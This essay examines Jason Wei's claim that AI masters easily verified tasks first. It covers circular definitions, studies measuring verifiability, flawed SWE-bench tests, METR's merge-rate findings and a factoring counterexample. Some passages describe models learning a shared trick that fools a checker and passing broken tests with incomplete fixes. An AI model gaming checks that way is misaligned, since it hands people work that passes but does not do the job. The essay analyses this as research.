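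The obstacles to checking a task have different remedies. More money buys more robot trials, and a forecast can be checked by waiting, but neither money nor time will settle what a client meant by "make it feel more modern". We would therefore expect AI to learn tasks that are merely expensive to check well before tasks with no agreed standard. That prediction doesn't follow from a thesis that treats them all as one category. Defenders of such a thesis can also decide afterwards which kind of difficulty they meant, saying that business forecasts were checkable all along if AI soon becomes good at them, or that the feedback was too slow if it doesn't.

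### Making a task verifiable

Checkability can also change. Wei notes that some work done beforehand can make a task much easier to check, as an answer key does for competition mathematics. Somebody has to work out the key, but only once, and a developer can then use it to check any number of attempts. An incomplete key helps less. For Wei's example, "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would confirm many answers quickly, but a program that rejected every name missing from the list would reject plenty of real Dutch players.

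Test cases are the equivalent for programming, and Wei asks only that they have "ample coverage". Finding out whether coverage is ample can take a lot of work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an AI has to fix real bugs and its fixes are graded by running a set of tests. When 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and 68.3% of the tasks were discarded for various reasons. The benchmark's improved version consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. A year later, 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. Before the review, many people would have called all of these tasks easy to verify.

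A key or a set of tests belongs to particular questions. *Rethinking Verifiability* separates solving a single problem that has its own check from training on a class of problems whose answers the developer happens to know. AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check system, does the former. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that fits around 11 hexagons of a given size. A program can confirm that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so nobody needs a key. (It can say which of two arrangements is smaller, but not that no smaller one exists.)

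A prediction that AI will master checkable tasks first has to specify whether a good check must exist during training, during use or both. In competition mathematics, a developer trains a model on old problems with known answers, hoping that it will also get better at new ones, for which it has no answer to check against. If the model fails on a new problem, a proponent of the claim could say that it had no way to check its answer, but that was also true of every new problem it got right. In some tasks, the model may be able to make a partial check during use, such as writing tests from a user's instructions before it writes the program.

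Asking for the answer in a different form can also make a task checkable. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that is hard to verify, because someone has to check every step of the proof. That is true of a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, but if the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, a person only has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

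Without such a language, checking proofs is slow. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of expert work to grade 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad problems, an average of more than two and a half hours each. At that rate, grading the 5.3 million attempts in the DeepSeek training run would take over 13 million hours.

Karpathy has since suggested that enough preparation can make nearly any task checkable. If so, calling a task checkable in principle barely distinguishes it from other tasks, and the thesis has to be about which tasks have a good checker by a given date, or how much work it takes to build one.

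### Whether "low noise" already means success

Of the properties on Wei's list, low noise looks the most likely to be circular. It requires the verdict to be "as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible", and a check can meet this requirement even when every attempt fails. For example, a computer can check a proposed factor of a large number by dividing, and it will correctly reject a million wrong factors in a row. The thesis would be true by definition if low noise also required AI to produce good solutions.

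A subtler problem is that a correlation always describes a particular set of attempts. If every attempt is wrong, quality doesn't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. If very few are right, even a good checker will have a fairly weak correlation with quality.

Suppose a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A weak model makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 are right. The checker accepts 95 of the right answers, but it also accepts 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 293 accepted answers are right, or about 32%. A stronger model gets 5,000 of its 10,000 attempts right. The same checker now accepts 4,750 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so about 98% of what it accepts is right. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the attempts are right, then

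$$\text{fraction of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)}$$

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Improvement, in percentage points | Correlation between verdict and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 32.4% | 31.4 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 97.9% | 47.9 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 9.8 | 0.80 |

The improvement is what a user would gain by having the model try again until the checker accepts an answer.

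The last column shows the problem with Wei's wording. The checker is the same in every row, but judged by correlation it is noisy for the model that gets 1% right and quite clean for the one that gets 50% right. If a proponent explains the weak model's failure by pointing to the low correlation, the explanation is circular, even though Wei's definition isn't, because the correlation is low partly as a result of that failure. The proponent can avoid this by reporting the rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately, since neither depends on $p$.

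About two-thirds of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong. Training can still work, because a right answer has a 95% chance of receiving a reward and a wrong one only 2%. If the 198 accepted wrong answers have nothing in common, training should still favour the right ones. But if they all use the same trick, the trick receives about twice as many rewards as the real solution, and the model may well learn the trick instead.

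In practice the error rates aren't constant either, because better models make different mistakes. When 12 models tried to reproduce a paper on AI debate, GPT-4 Turbo often left empty placeholders where the hardest parts of the program should have been, which anyone who skimmed the code would have noticed. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the lying debater's turns, which turned a contest between two debaters into cooperation. A checker that only looked for missing parts would catch the placeholders but miss the subtle errors.

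As models improve, a task can become easier to check in one respect, because more attempts partly succeed and a checker can tell them apart, but harder in another, because the remaining errors are more difficult to spot. Whether a task is verifiable therefore depends on both the checker and the solver, and a proponent who doesn't specify the solver hasn't said enough to make a prediction.

### Three attempts at measurement

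A measure of checkability avoids circularity only if its result doesn't depend on whether AI later learns the task. Three research groups have published measurements that might meet this condition, although none set out to test the verifiability thesis.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 language models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions about science. The models answered the questions, then judged their own and other models' answers as "correct" or "incorrect" without seeing the answer key. The researchers scored both the answers and the judgments using the key or a program that applied the puzzle's rules. Across the nine benchmarks, accuracy at solving and accuracy at judging "correlate strongly", so tasks that were easy to solve tended to be easy to verify.

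Some of this correlation would appear even if the judges had no skill, so it is weaker support for the thesis than it sounds. A judge that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time when 90% of the answers are right, and 20% of the time when 20% are, so its accuracy exactly matches the solver's. Even if one could subtract this effect, the result wouldn't show which came first, because a model that knows a lot of chemistry will be better both at answering chemistry questions and at marking them.

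Lu and colleagues don't rely on accuracy alone. They prefer what they call verifier gain, the improvement in the third column of the table above:

$$\text{gain} = \text{fraction of accepted answers that are right} - \text{fraction of all answers that are right}$$

The calculated gain from adding a judge predicted the actual improvement well across 144 pairings of a solver with a judge. In each pairing, the solver could try up to ten times, stopping when the judge accepted an answer. The calculation is useful for deciding whether to add a judge to a system. But its formula includes the solver's success rate, so it can't predict success independently.

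A model's gain from checking its own answers can fall as it learns. Lu and colleagues compared two families of Qwen models, made by Alibaba, before and after training in reasoning. The trained models solved far more problems, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their work. One likely reason is that strong models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the newer Qwen family's outputs, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If we measured checkability by this gain, tasks would become less checkable as the model mastered them.

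The most promising result for the thesis is the pattern across the nine tasks. Sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems and a kind of logic puzzle were easier to judge, relative to how hard they were to solve, than the tests of knowledge. This makes sense because you can check a Sudoku without being able to solve it, but you generally have to know a fact to check it. (Matrix multiplication was in the harder group. Lu and colleagues say it has no shortcut for checking, but Freivalds's method is one.) Following Meehl's answer to the circularity charge, one could use this grouping to predict which tasks will be easy for other models to judge.

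How well a model can judge answers unaided would still be the wrong kind of checkability for a claim about training. All nine benchmarks come with a key or a rule, so a training program could score any of them with almost no effort. A model has difficulty judging answers to the hard science questions in GPQA, for example, but a developer with the answer key can mark them instantly. Someone predicting AI's progress from this study would expect science questions to lag behind mathematics, while someone using Wei's list would expect little difference between them.

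*Hard2Verify* comes closer to an independent measure, because people judged which steps were correct. Pandit and colleagues had three leading models of 2025 write solutions to 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions. Most of the problems asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians, most with advanced degrees, graded all 1,860 steps with the official solutions at hand. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, failed to justify a claim or relied on an earlier mistake. The researchers then had 29 AI verifiers grade the same steps.

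Each verifier's score is the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. A verifier that accepts every step therefore scores only 50, even when most steps are correct and its plain accuracy would be high. GPT-5 scored 86.5 and GPT-4.1 only 56.2. The weaker verifiers did badly because they accepted nearly every step.

The experts' grades don't depend on whether AI will later learn to write proofs, so before training anything, a developer could use them to measure how often an AI verifier accepts incorrect proofs. A proponent who published those rates in advance would avoid the charge of circularity. But a verifier's error rate on one model's proofs may not hold for the next model's. The three models that wrote solutions also served as verifiers, and all three most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them at writing solutions.

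The ranking of the verifiers also roughly matched how good they were at hard mathematics, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that verifying may require a certain level of solving ability. If so, "proofs have become easy for AI to check" and "AI has become good at proofs" partly describe the same development, and the first is not much use for forecasting the second. This problem doesn't arise with a calculator or with Lean, because their reliability doesn't depend on the solver's ability.

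Pandit and colleagues offer some evidence that the two abilities are separate, though it is weaker than it looks. When the three models graded their own solutions, the share of steps they graded correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. But a model that approved all its own steps would get the same score for grading as for solving, so to score higher at grading, it only has to reject a few more wrong steps than correct ones.

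Veritas takes the solver out of the picture altogether. It is a system that gets an AI to write a verifier for a task before anyone has attempted the task. The AI receives the instructions and the starting files, but no solution, no official tests and no attempts. Zhang and colleagues then compare the resulting verifier's verdicts with those of the benchmark's official verifier, after screening the official verifiers for defects. They use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

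$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two verifiers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each returns "pass". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the AI fails to produce a working verifier, Zhang and colleagues count every missing verdict as wrong.

One of their benchmarks, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for airlines and banks. In one task, a verifier approved a conversation because it contained a date of birth, even though the database had no record of an identity check. Veritas instructs the AI to trust the database over the conversation when both are relevant to a requirement, and its verifier rejected the attempt. Over 58 tasks of this kind, Veritas reached a kappa of 0.79. Zhang and colleagues gave the same language model to seven ordinary coding agents, which differ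 in the tools and instructions they put around the model. The agents' kappas ranged from 0.16 to 0.73.

That range makes it hard to treat kappa as a property of the task, because the tasks and the model stayed the same and only the surrounding software differed. A proponent could deal with this by comparing tasks under one fixed model and set of software. By that method, Veritas did much better at writing verifiers for the customer-service tasks than for the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, where its kappa was only 0.47. Its verifiers there were mainly too strict, accepting just 45% of the reference solutions, which were known to be correct.

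This is the best protected of the three against circularity. Whoever writes the verifier can't adjust it to suit the outcome, because there is no outcome yet. The researchers constructed most of the attempts used for scoring, such as a correct solution, an empty one and a correct one with a piece missing, so the mix of right and wrong answers doesn't depend on how good AI is at the task. But real attempts may be harder to judge than constructed ones.

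The measure isn't completely independent, however. Writing a good test for a task probably draws on some of the same knowledge as doing it, and the language model's training data may have included the public benchmarks. Researchers can also compute a kappa only for benchmarks that have an official verifier, which excludes most of the tasks that people call hard to verify. And Zhang and colleagues have not yet used these verifiers to improve an AI, so nobody knows whether AI learns tasks with a higher kappa sooner.

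## What counts as solved, and as possible to solve

Testing whether AI learns tasks sooner when they have better checks requires deciding when it has learned them. Wei's law makes this hard because it has no date and no definition of "possible" or "solved". Under its second sentence, AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

### A prediction without a deadline

In logical notation, the sentence has this form:

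$$\forall x\,\big[(P(x) \land V(x)) \Rightarrow \exists t\; S(x,t)\big]$$

Here $P(x)$ means that task $x$ is possible to solve, $V(x)$ that it is easy to verify, and $S(x,t)$ that AI has solved it by time $t$. The claim is then that AI eventually solves every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. To refute it, a critic would need such a task that AI will never solve, and waiting can't establish that, because AI may still solve a task after failing at it for thirty years.

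Philosophers call sentences like this "all-and-some" statements. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, discusses John Watkins's view that nobody can refute a statement such as "For every metal there is an acid that dissolves it", because if a metal resists the first thousand acids, the next one might work. Watkins allowed that such a statement can be refuted if it sets a limit of place or number, such as requiring the acid to be in the next room, where we can go and look.

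Mongin shows that a claim of this form can be falsified. Economists assume that for every consumer there is a function that gives each bundle of goods a number, with higher numbers for bundles the consumer likes better. A few choices can refute this assumption, even though there are infinitely many such functions and it looks as safe from refutation as the claim about acids. Suppose a consumer prefers A to B, finds B at least as good as C, and finds C at least as good as A. The number for A would have to be higher than itself, so no function can fit these choices.

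Nothing similar can happen to Wei's sentence. If AI fails at a task for ten years, it could still solve the task later. A mathematical proof that no solution exists would rule that out, but it would also show that the task was impossible to solve, so the sentence wouldn't apply to it.

A deadline $d$ removes the problem:

$$\forall x\,\big[(P(x) \land V(x)) \Rightarrow S(x,d)\big]$$

Now a single possible, easily checked task that AI hasn't solved by $d$ is a counterexample. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* comes close to setting such a date with its rough deadline of "the next few years" from July 2025. A task of this kind still unsolved in 2029 would refute the claim if "few" means three, but not if it means five.

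The dated forecast also covers fewer tasks than the law, since it applies only to problems with all five properties, including continuous reward. Taken literally, it is bound to be false, because there are infinitely many such problems. For example, Wei's puzzle of packing 11 hexagons can be extended to 12, 13 and so on. A sensible reading would cover only problems that people have seriously tried to solve with AI, but a proponent of that reading would need a record of who tried and how hard.

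### Three readings of "possible"

Suppose a device generates a random string of 300 digits, and for each guess it reports only "right" or "wrong". A solution exists and the check is instant, free of errors and beyond dispute. But there are $10^{300}$ possible strings. If every atom in the observable universe made a trillion guesses a second for a trillion years, together they would try fewer than one in $10^{188}$ of them. So if "possible to solve" means only that a solution exists, Wei's sentence is false for all practical purposes. (Factoring very large numbers is a less artificial example.)

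The law's second sentence requires only that a task be easy to verify, and Wei cites pass-or-fail benchmarks as evidence for it. This weakens an objection that a proponent might raise, that the device gives no partial credit. Partial credit would make the task much easier. If the device reported how many digits were right, a simple program could find the string in fewer than 3,000 guesses by changing one digit at a time.

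"Possible" could instead mean that some method would find the solution with an amount of computing that somebody can afford. This excludes the random string, and the claim is no longer true by definition, because training may fail to discover an affordable method that exists. DeepSeek's model, for example, couldn't learn from a question it always got wrong, even if the method would be simple for anyone who knew it. On this reading, Wei is betting that developers will get around such obstacles whenever solutions are easy to check.

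It is hard to know beforehand whether a feasible method exists. The best evidence is that someone has already done the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that SWE-bench Verified, the improved 500-task version of the bug-fixing benchmark, includes only issues whose fixes the projects' maintainers had merged into the software. A person had therefore solved every task in it. Open problems in mathematics usually lack such evidence. A proponent of the claim can leave such a problem out of the forecast, or include it and accept that a failure will count against the claim.

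The third meaning is that AI can learn to find the solution. Wei's sentence then becomes "AI will solve every easily checked task that it can learn to solve". This isn't quite a tautology, because developers might never train AI on some of the tasks it could learn. The remaining claim is that they will eventually train it on all the easily checked ones, which doesn't help anyone work out which tasks AI can learn. And if the only evidence that AI can't learn a task is that it hasn't, no failure can count against the sentence.

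### When the task itself is broken

Critics suspect that when AI fails a task, proponents will simply declare it impossible. OpenAI made a very similar claim about SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but it had better evidence than the failures themselves.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that flawed tests or descriptions made 59.4% of the tasks extremely hard or impossible for anyone to solve. In one case, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description covers only one.

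Anyone can see the fault by reading the tests, without knowing how the model did, so counting these tasks as flawed is not an ad hoc rescue. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 tasks outside the audit are all sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5–10%.

But OpenAI audited only tasks that the model had trouble with. If the tasks it solved easily were just as flawed, the flaws wouldn't explain the failures. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, compares both kinds of task in a related benchmark. The team sorted tasks by how often a model solved them, and had an AI judge assess their quality from the instructions, the tests and the surrounding code. The share of bad tasks was much larger among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. The judge made a fair number of mistakes when checked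 against human reviewers, especially about whether the tests matched the instructions, but it didn't base its verdicts on the model's success.

GPT-5.2 later solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a task on the Django software, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. That information was apparently in its training data. Whether a task is possible therefore depends on what information the solver already has, and a forecast should specify that along with the computing budget.

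OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. But the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. This is possible because the tests for some broken tasks check so little that an incomplete fix passes. A proponent who discounts failures on broken tasks must also discount successes on them.

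### Passing the tests and pleasing the maintainer

"Solved" can mean that an attempt passes the check, that it satisfies the person who wanted the work, or that AI does the job reliably. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has produced the best evidence on how far passing the check falls short of satisfying that person.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The changes were attempts at 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, without being told which changes came from AI.

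The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. To allow for this, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. Merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

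The choice of standard makes a large difference to forecasts. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a human about 50 minutes, if success means passing the tests. If success means that a maintainer would merge the result, the estimate falls to 8 minutes.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made things easier for the models.

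Newer studies have found gaps of the same kind. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a benchmark on which 57% of one AI agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. On a newer benchmark with 450 tasks, the best of six leading agents wrote working, secure code 25.1% of the time.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to turn the maintainers' judgment into a check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a solution to each task, spending over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In one task, the model had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, so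 a test of the output alone would not have caught the problem. The solution failed because the two methods could start behaving differently if someone later changed the function.

In June 2026 the best model scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by late October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on a harder new version. The versions differ, so the change from June is only a rough measure of progress, but it suggests the gap METR found in older models has been narrowing.

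### Doing the job

A maintainer can be satisfied with work that fails. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Measurements confirmed the promised improvement in 18 of them, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Many of the changes came with their own tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them wasn't evidence of an improvement.

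Maintainers also reject work for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked at 306 rejected AI fixes and found that the most common reason was that the fix was no longer relevant, for instance because someone else had already fixed the problem. METR avoided this by asking maintainers whether they would merge a change into the project as it was at the time. Anyone measuring success by ordinary merge records would have to filter out such cases.

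*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) proposes judging a coding agent by the burden its code places on the project over time. That is closer to what people want from a programmer, but it may take years to measure. If "solved" means doing well by this standard, programming has no quick check, even when the code comes with fast tests.

Reliability is an even stricter standard, since someone who hands over a job usually wants it done every time. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in a simulated office, reports a measure called pass^3 that counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all three runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of three successes is $p^3$, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would score 73%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time would score 34%.

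By the same arithmetic, a model can pass most of its tests but complete few assignments, so a low completion rate doesn't by itself mean that the tests missed something important. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports on SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company where the two best models passed about 63% of the tests for their assignments but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. If completing an assignment meant passing six independent tests, a model that passed 63% of tests would complete only about 6% of assignments. Real tests aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

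### A bad verifier or a failed prediction?

Proponents and critics can both cite METR's result as evidence. A proponent can say that AI learned to pass tests because developers can check whether code passes them, and that it did worse on the maintainers' other requirements because the tests didn't cover them. On this view, the tests were a bad verifier, and the result doesn't count against the thesis. A critic can say that Wei gave programming with test cases as an example of an easily checked task, and that if AI had mastered it, maintainers would want the code.

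Whether the forecast succeeded depends on which task the proponent named beforehand. If the forecast was that AI would pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, it came true, and the maintainers' opinions don't matter. If it was that AI would fix bugs in open-source software to the maintainers' satisfaction, the models in METR's study fell short. To blame the tests for this, the proponent needs evidence beyond the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments. Anyone who follows Wei would also find it awkward to call these tests noisy, since Wei says virtually all popular benchmarks have low noise, and SWE-bench Verified was one of the most popular.

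The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes help a little. In some cases the change didn't fix the bug, so the tests accepted a wrong answer by their own standard. In others the code worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Tests of behaviour don't usually cover those things, so it is less clear that the tests were wrong. They were wrong by the definition in *The Verification Horizon*, which calls a test-based reward faithful only if passing means "success on the true task intent". The Qwen team also argues that people often can't say everything they want until they see a result that lacks it, so every verifier only approximates what they intended.

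That is probably true, but if every verifier falls short of what somebody intended, a proponent can blame the verifier for any failure. That reply is useful only if someone has measured the verifier's error rate. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports, for example, that an independent judge disputed the verdicts of SWE-Bench Pro's tests in 32.4% of runs, but disputed those of DeepSWE, whose makers wrote new verifiers by hand, in only 1.4%.

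A proponent can use figures like these to make a prediction that might fail. If bad checks caused the gap, models trained against checks whose results rarely differ from maintainers' decisions should get a larger share of their test-passing work merged than similar models trained against the old tests. If they don't, the critic is right. METR's data can't settle this, because SWE-bench's tests were used to evaluate the models, and the study has no information about which checks the developers used in training. The models may also have already been able to write what the maintainers wanted, but nobody had asked them to.

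Better checks can also make a task harder, which complicates the comparison. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* compares two automatic checks on the same programming tasks. One runs tests, and the other requires a proof in Lean that the program is correct. The models it covers scored at or near 100% on the tests but less than 10% on the proofs, with up to ten retries. The Lean check is more reliable, but it requires models to write a proof as well as a program, so the lower score doesn't show that they failed at the original task.

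METR's study includes a small test of the forecast that AI masters checkable tasks first. It is easy to check whether code passes its tests, but harder to check whether a maintainer would merge it, which is partly a matter of taste, as the 68% figure shows. The forecast therefore implies faster progress on passing tests. METR found that the merge rate rose more slowly than the test pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). But when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence either way. The gap between the two rates is not evidence for the forecast either, because METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, which made the merge standard harder to meet from the start.

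### Which tasks become benchmarks

Wei's main evidence for the law is AI's record on popular benchmarks, which are nearly all easy to check because, as Wei says, others "would struggle to become popular". Suppose there are 100 popular benchmarks, all easy to check, and AI has solved 90. To see whether checkability made a difference, we need to know how many hard-to-check tasks AI mastered over the same period. A figure of 30% would support the thesis, while 90% would suggest that checkability doesn't matter. We can't get that figure from the history of popular benchmarks, because hardly anyone built or used benchmarks for hard-to-check tasks.

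A good reply is that the claim that AI will solve every easily checked task is only about easily checked tasks, so it doesn't need a comparison group, just as someone testing whether all swans are white doesn't need to look at ducks. Only Wei's first sentence, which says that AI is easier to train on more verifiable tasks, requires the comparison. Besides, benchmark builders look for tasks that AI fails. *CoworkerBench*, for example, kept only tasks that at least one of four tested models had failed at least once. AI could easily have kept doing badly on tasks chosen this way, but it later did well on those in SWE-Bench Pro.

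But the reply supports only part of the law. Benchmark makers want tasks that are hard for AI but known to be possible, so they tend to choose bugs that someone has fixed and questions with an answer key. Success on these is evidence that AI will master easily checked tasks that people can already do. It is much weaker evidence about open problems such as packing hexagons, which have no answer key.

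Benchmarks on which AI makes progress may also be more likely to become popular. If every model scores zero on a benchmark for years, developers can't use it to compare models and have little reason to report the scores. It is also unclear which benchmarks count as solved. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified when the best score was around 81%, because of the flawed tests and because models had seen some of the answers in training. It also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks count as solved if "solved" means that scores have stopped being informative, but not if it means that AI has been shown to do the work.

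A comparison group of tasks that are hard to check is easier to find now than when Wei wrote. OpenAI gives GDPval, a set of professional tasks whose solutions are graded by trained reviewers, as an example of a slower and more expensive approach. But a task can leave the group when someone builds an easier way to check it. Judging whether a maintainer would merge a piece of code used to take a maintainer's time for every attempt. FrontierCode spent over 40 hours on each task to build a check that now runs automatically. Anyone comparing the two groups would therefore have to record how each task was checked at the time. Otherwise, progress made before the automatic check existed would count in favour of checkability.

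## Cheap checks without success

The most direct evidence against the verifiability thesis would be a task that AI still can't learn despite a fast, accurate and undisputed check. On 18 November 2025, Alperen Keles, the programmer whose earlier post Wei had recommended, proposed factoring, which means splitting a whole number into the primes that multiply to give it.

### The factoring counterexample

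Keles made a four-step argument against the increasingly common view that the more verifiable a task is, the better models get at it.

1. If that view is right, AI should be able to solve any perfectly verifiable task completely.
2. Factoring is perfectly verifiable, because anyone can multiply the proposed factors and compare the result with the original number.
3. Training won't produce a model that can factor every number, because as far as anyone knows there is no pattern for the model to pick up.
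4. So AI can't solve every perfectly verifiable task, and the view is wrong.

Step 2 needs a small correction because the checker must also test whether each factor is prime. Otherwise, someone could claim that 91 is prime and submit "91" as its only factor, and the multiplication would come out right even though 91 is 7 × 13. Fast primality tests exist, so factoring still has about as good a check as any task could have.

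A defender of Wei would object to step 1, because Wei's law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". A number's prime factors always exist, but finding them may take more computing power than anyone has. But Wei ends *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* by imagining "a world where anything we can measure will be solved", without requiring that the task be possible, and factoring is a good counterexample to that.

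Factoring is also a problem for Wei's claim that ease of training is proportional to verifiability. A computer can check the product of two 130-digit numbers in a fraction of a second, and it can check the factors of a 260-digit number just as fast. But multiplying is far easier than factoring. So the claim can be true only for tasks that are otherwise about equally hard.

### What mathematicians know about factoring

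Keles supports step 3 by saying, wrongly, that nobody has found a method essentially better than brute force. Brute force here is trial division, which tries every divisor up to the number's square root. Adding ten digits to the number adds five to its square root, so the work grows by a factor of 100,000. But Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* reports that Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor a 250-digit number in 2020, expected a particular 260-digit number to take only about three times as much computing.

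A small example shows how one can beat trial division. To factor 1,649, take squares slightly larger than it and subtract 1,649. From 41² = 1,681 this leaves 32, and from 43² = 1,849 it leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is, since 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². The product 41 × 43 is 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649. It follows that 1,649 divides

$$114^2 - 80^2 = (114-80)(114+80) = 34 \times 194$$

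The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The quadratic sieve does this on a large scale. It collects remainders that have only small prime factors, as 32 and 200 do, until some of them have a product that is a square. For a number with $n$ binary digits, the blog post *quadratic sieve* estimates about $2^{n/2}$ steps for trial division and $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ for the sieve, leaving out a slowly growing factor in the exponent. The program *cuda-mpqs* uses a version of the sieve to factor a 100-digit challenge number, which could take up to $10^{50}$ steps by trial division, in 51 seconds on one data-centre chip.

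An even faster method for very large numbers is the number field sieve. Its running time grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\Big(\big(\tfrac{64}{9}\big)^{1/3} (\ln N)^{1/3} (\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number to be factored. This is "sub-exponential", meaning that it grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of digits, but still faster than any fixed power of it. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that six AI-generated papers from Google Research proved the sieve's running time without the unproven assumptions that earlier analyses had needed. The papers didn't make it faster.

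So factoring has patterns that people have exploited. Step 3 still holds in a weaker form, because no published method lets an ordinary computer factor numbers of any size in a reasonable time. Rumours of such a method circulated in November 2026, but according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), no lab had published a factoring algorithm by 28 November.

Keles makes an important qualification, which is that patterns are absent only "to the best of our knowledge". Cryptographers had adopted certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) because they believed that even quantum computers couldn't solve them efficiently. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that AI found a much faster quantum algorithm for some of these problems, though it is still too slow to be practical. AI may also find a much faster algorithm for factoring.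 If it does, the counterexample will turn out to be a task that AI hadn't learned yet.

### Does running an algorithm count?

Keles considers the reply that a model could learn arithmetic and then carry out a factoring algorithm step by step. Keles answers that this isn't what people mean when they say a model is getting better at something. For example, a model that gets better at chess learns patterns in the positions, but not necessarily the search procedure that traditional chess programs use.

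Less than a year later, an AI helped to set a factoring record in roughly the way this reply describes. In early September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored the 260-digit number RSA-260, then the largest of its kind to be factored. Hall wrote that AI seemingly wasn't involved, while kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits AI agents with helping. AI's role in the next record is clearer. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of a 270-digit number and says he found them "with Claude" on 19 September. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and the job took ten days and about 30 years of chip time.

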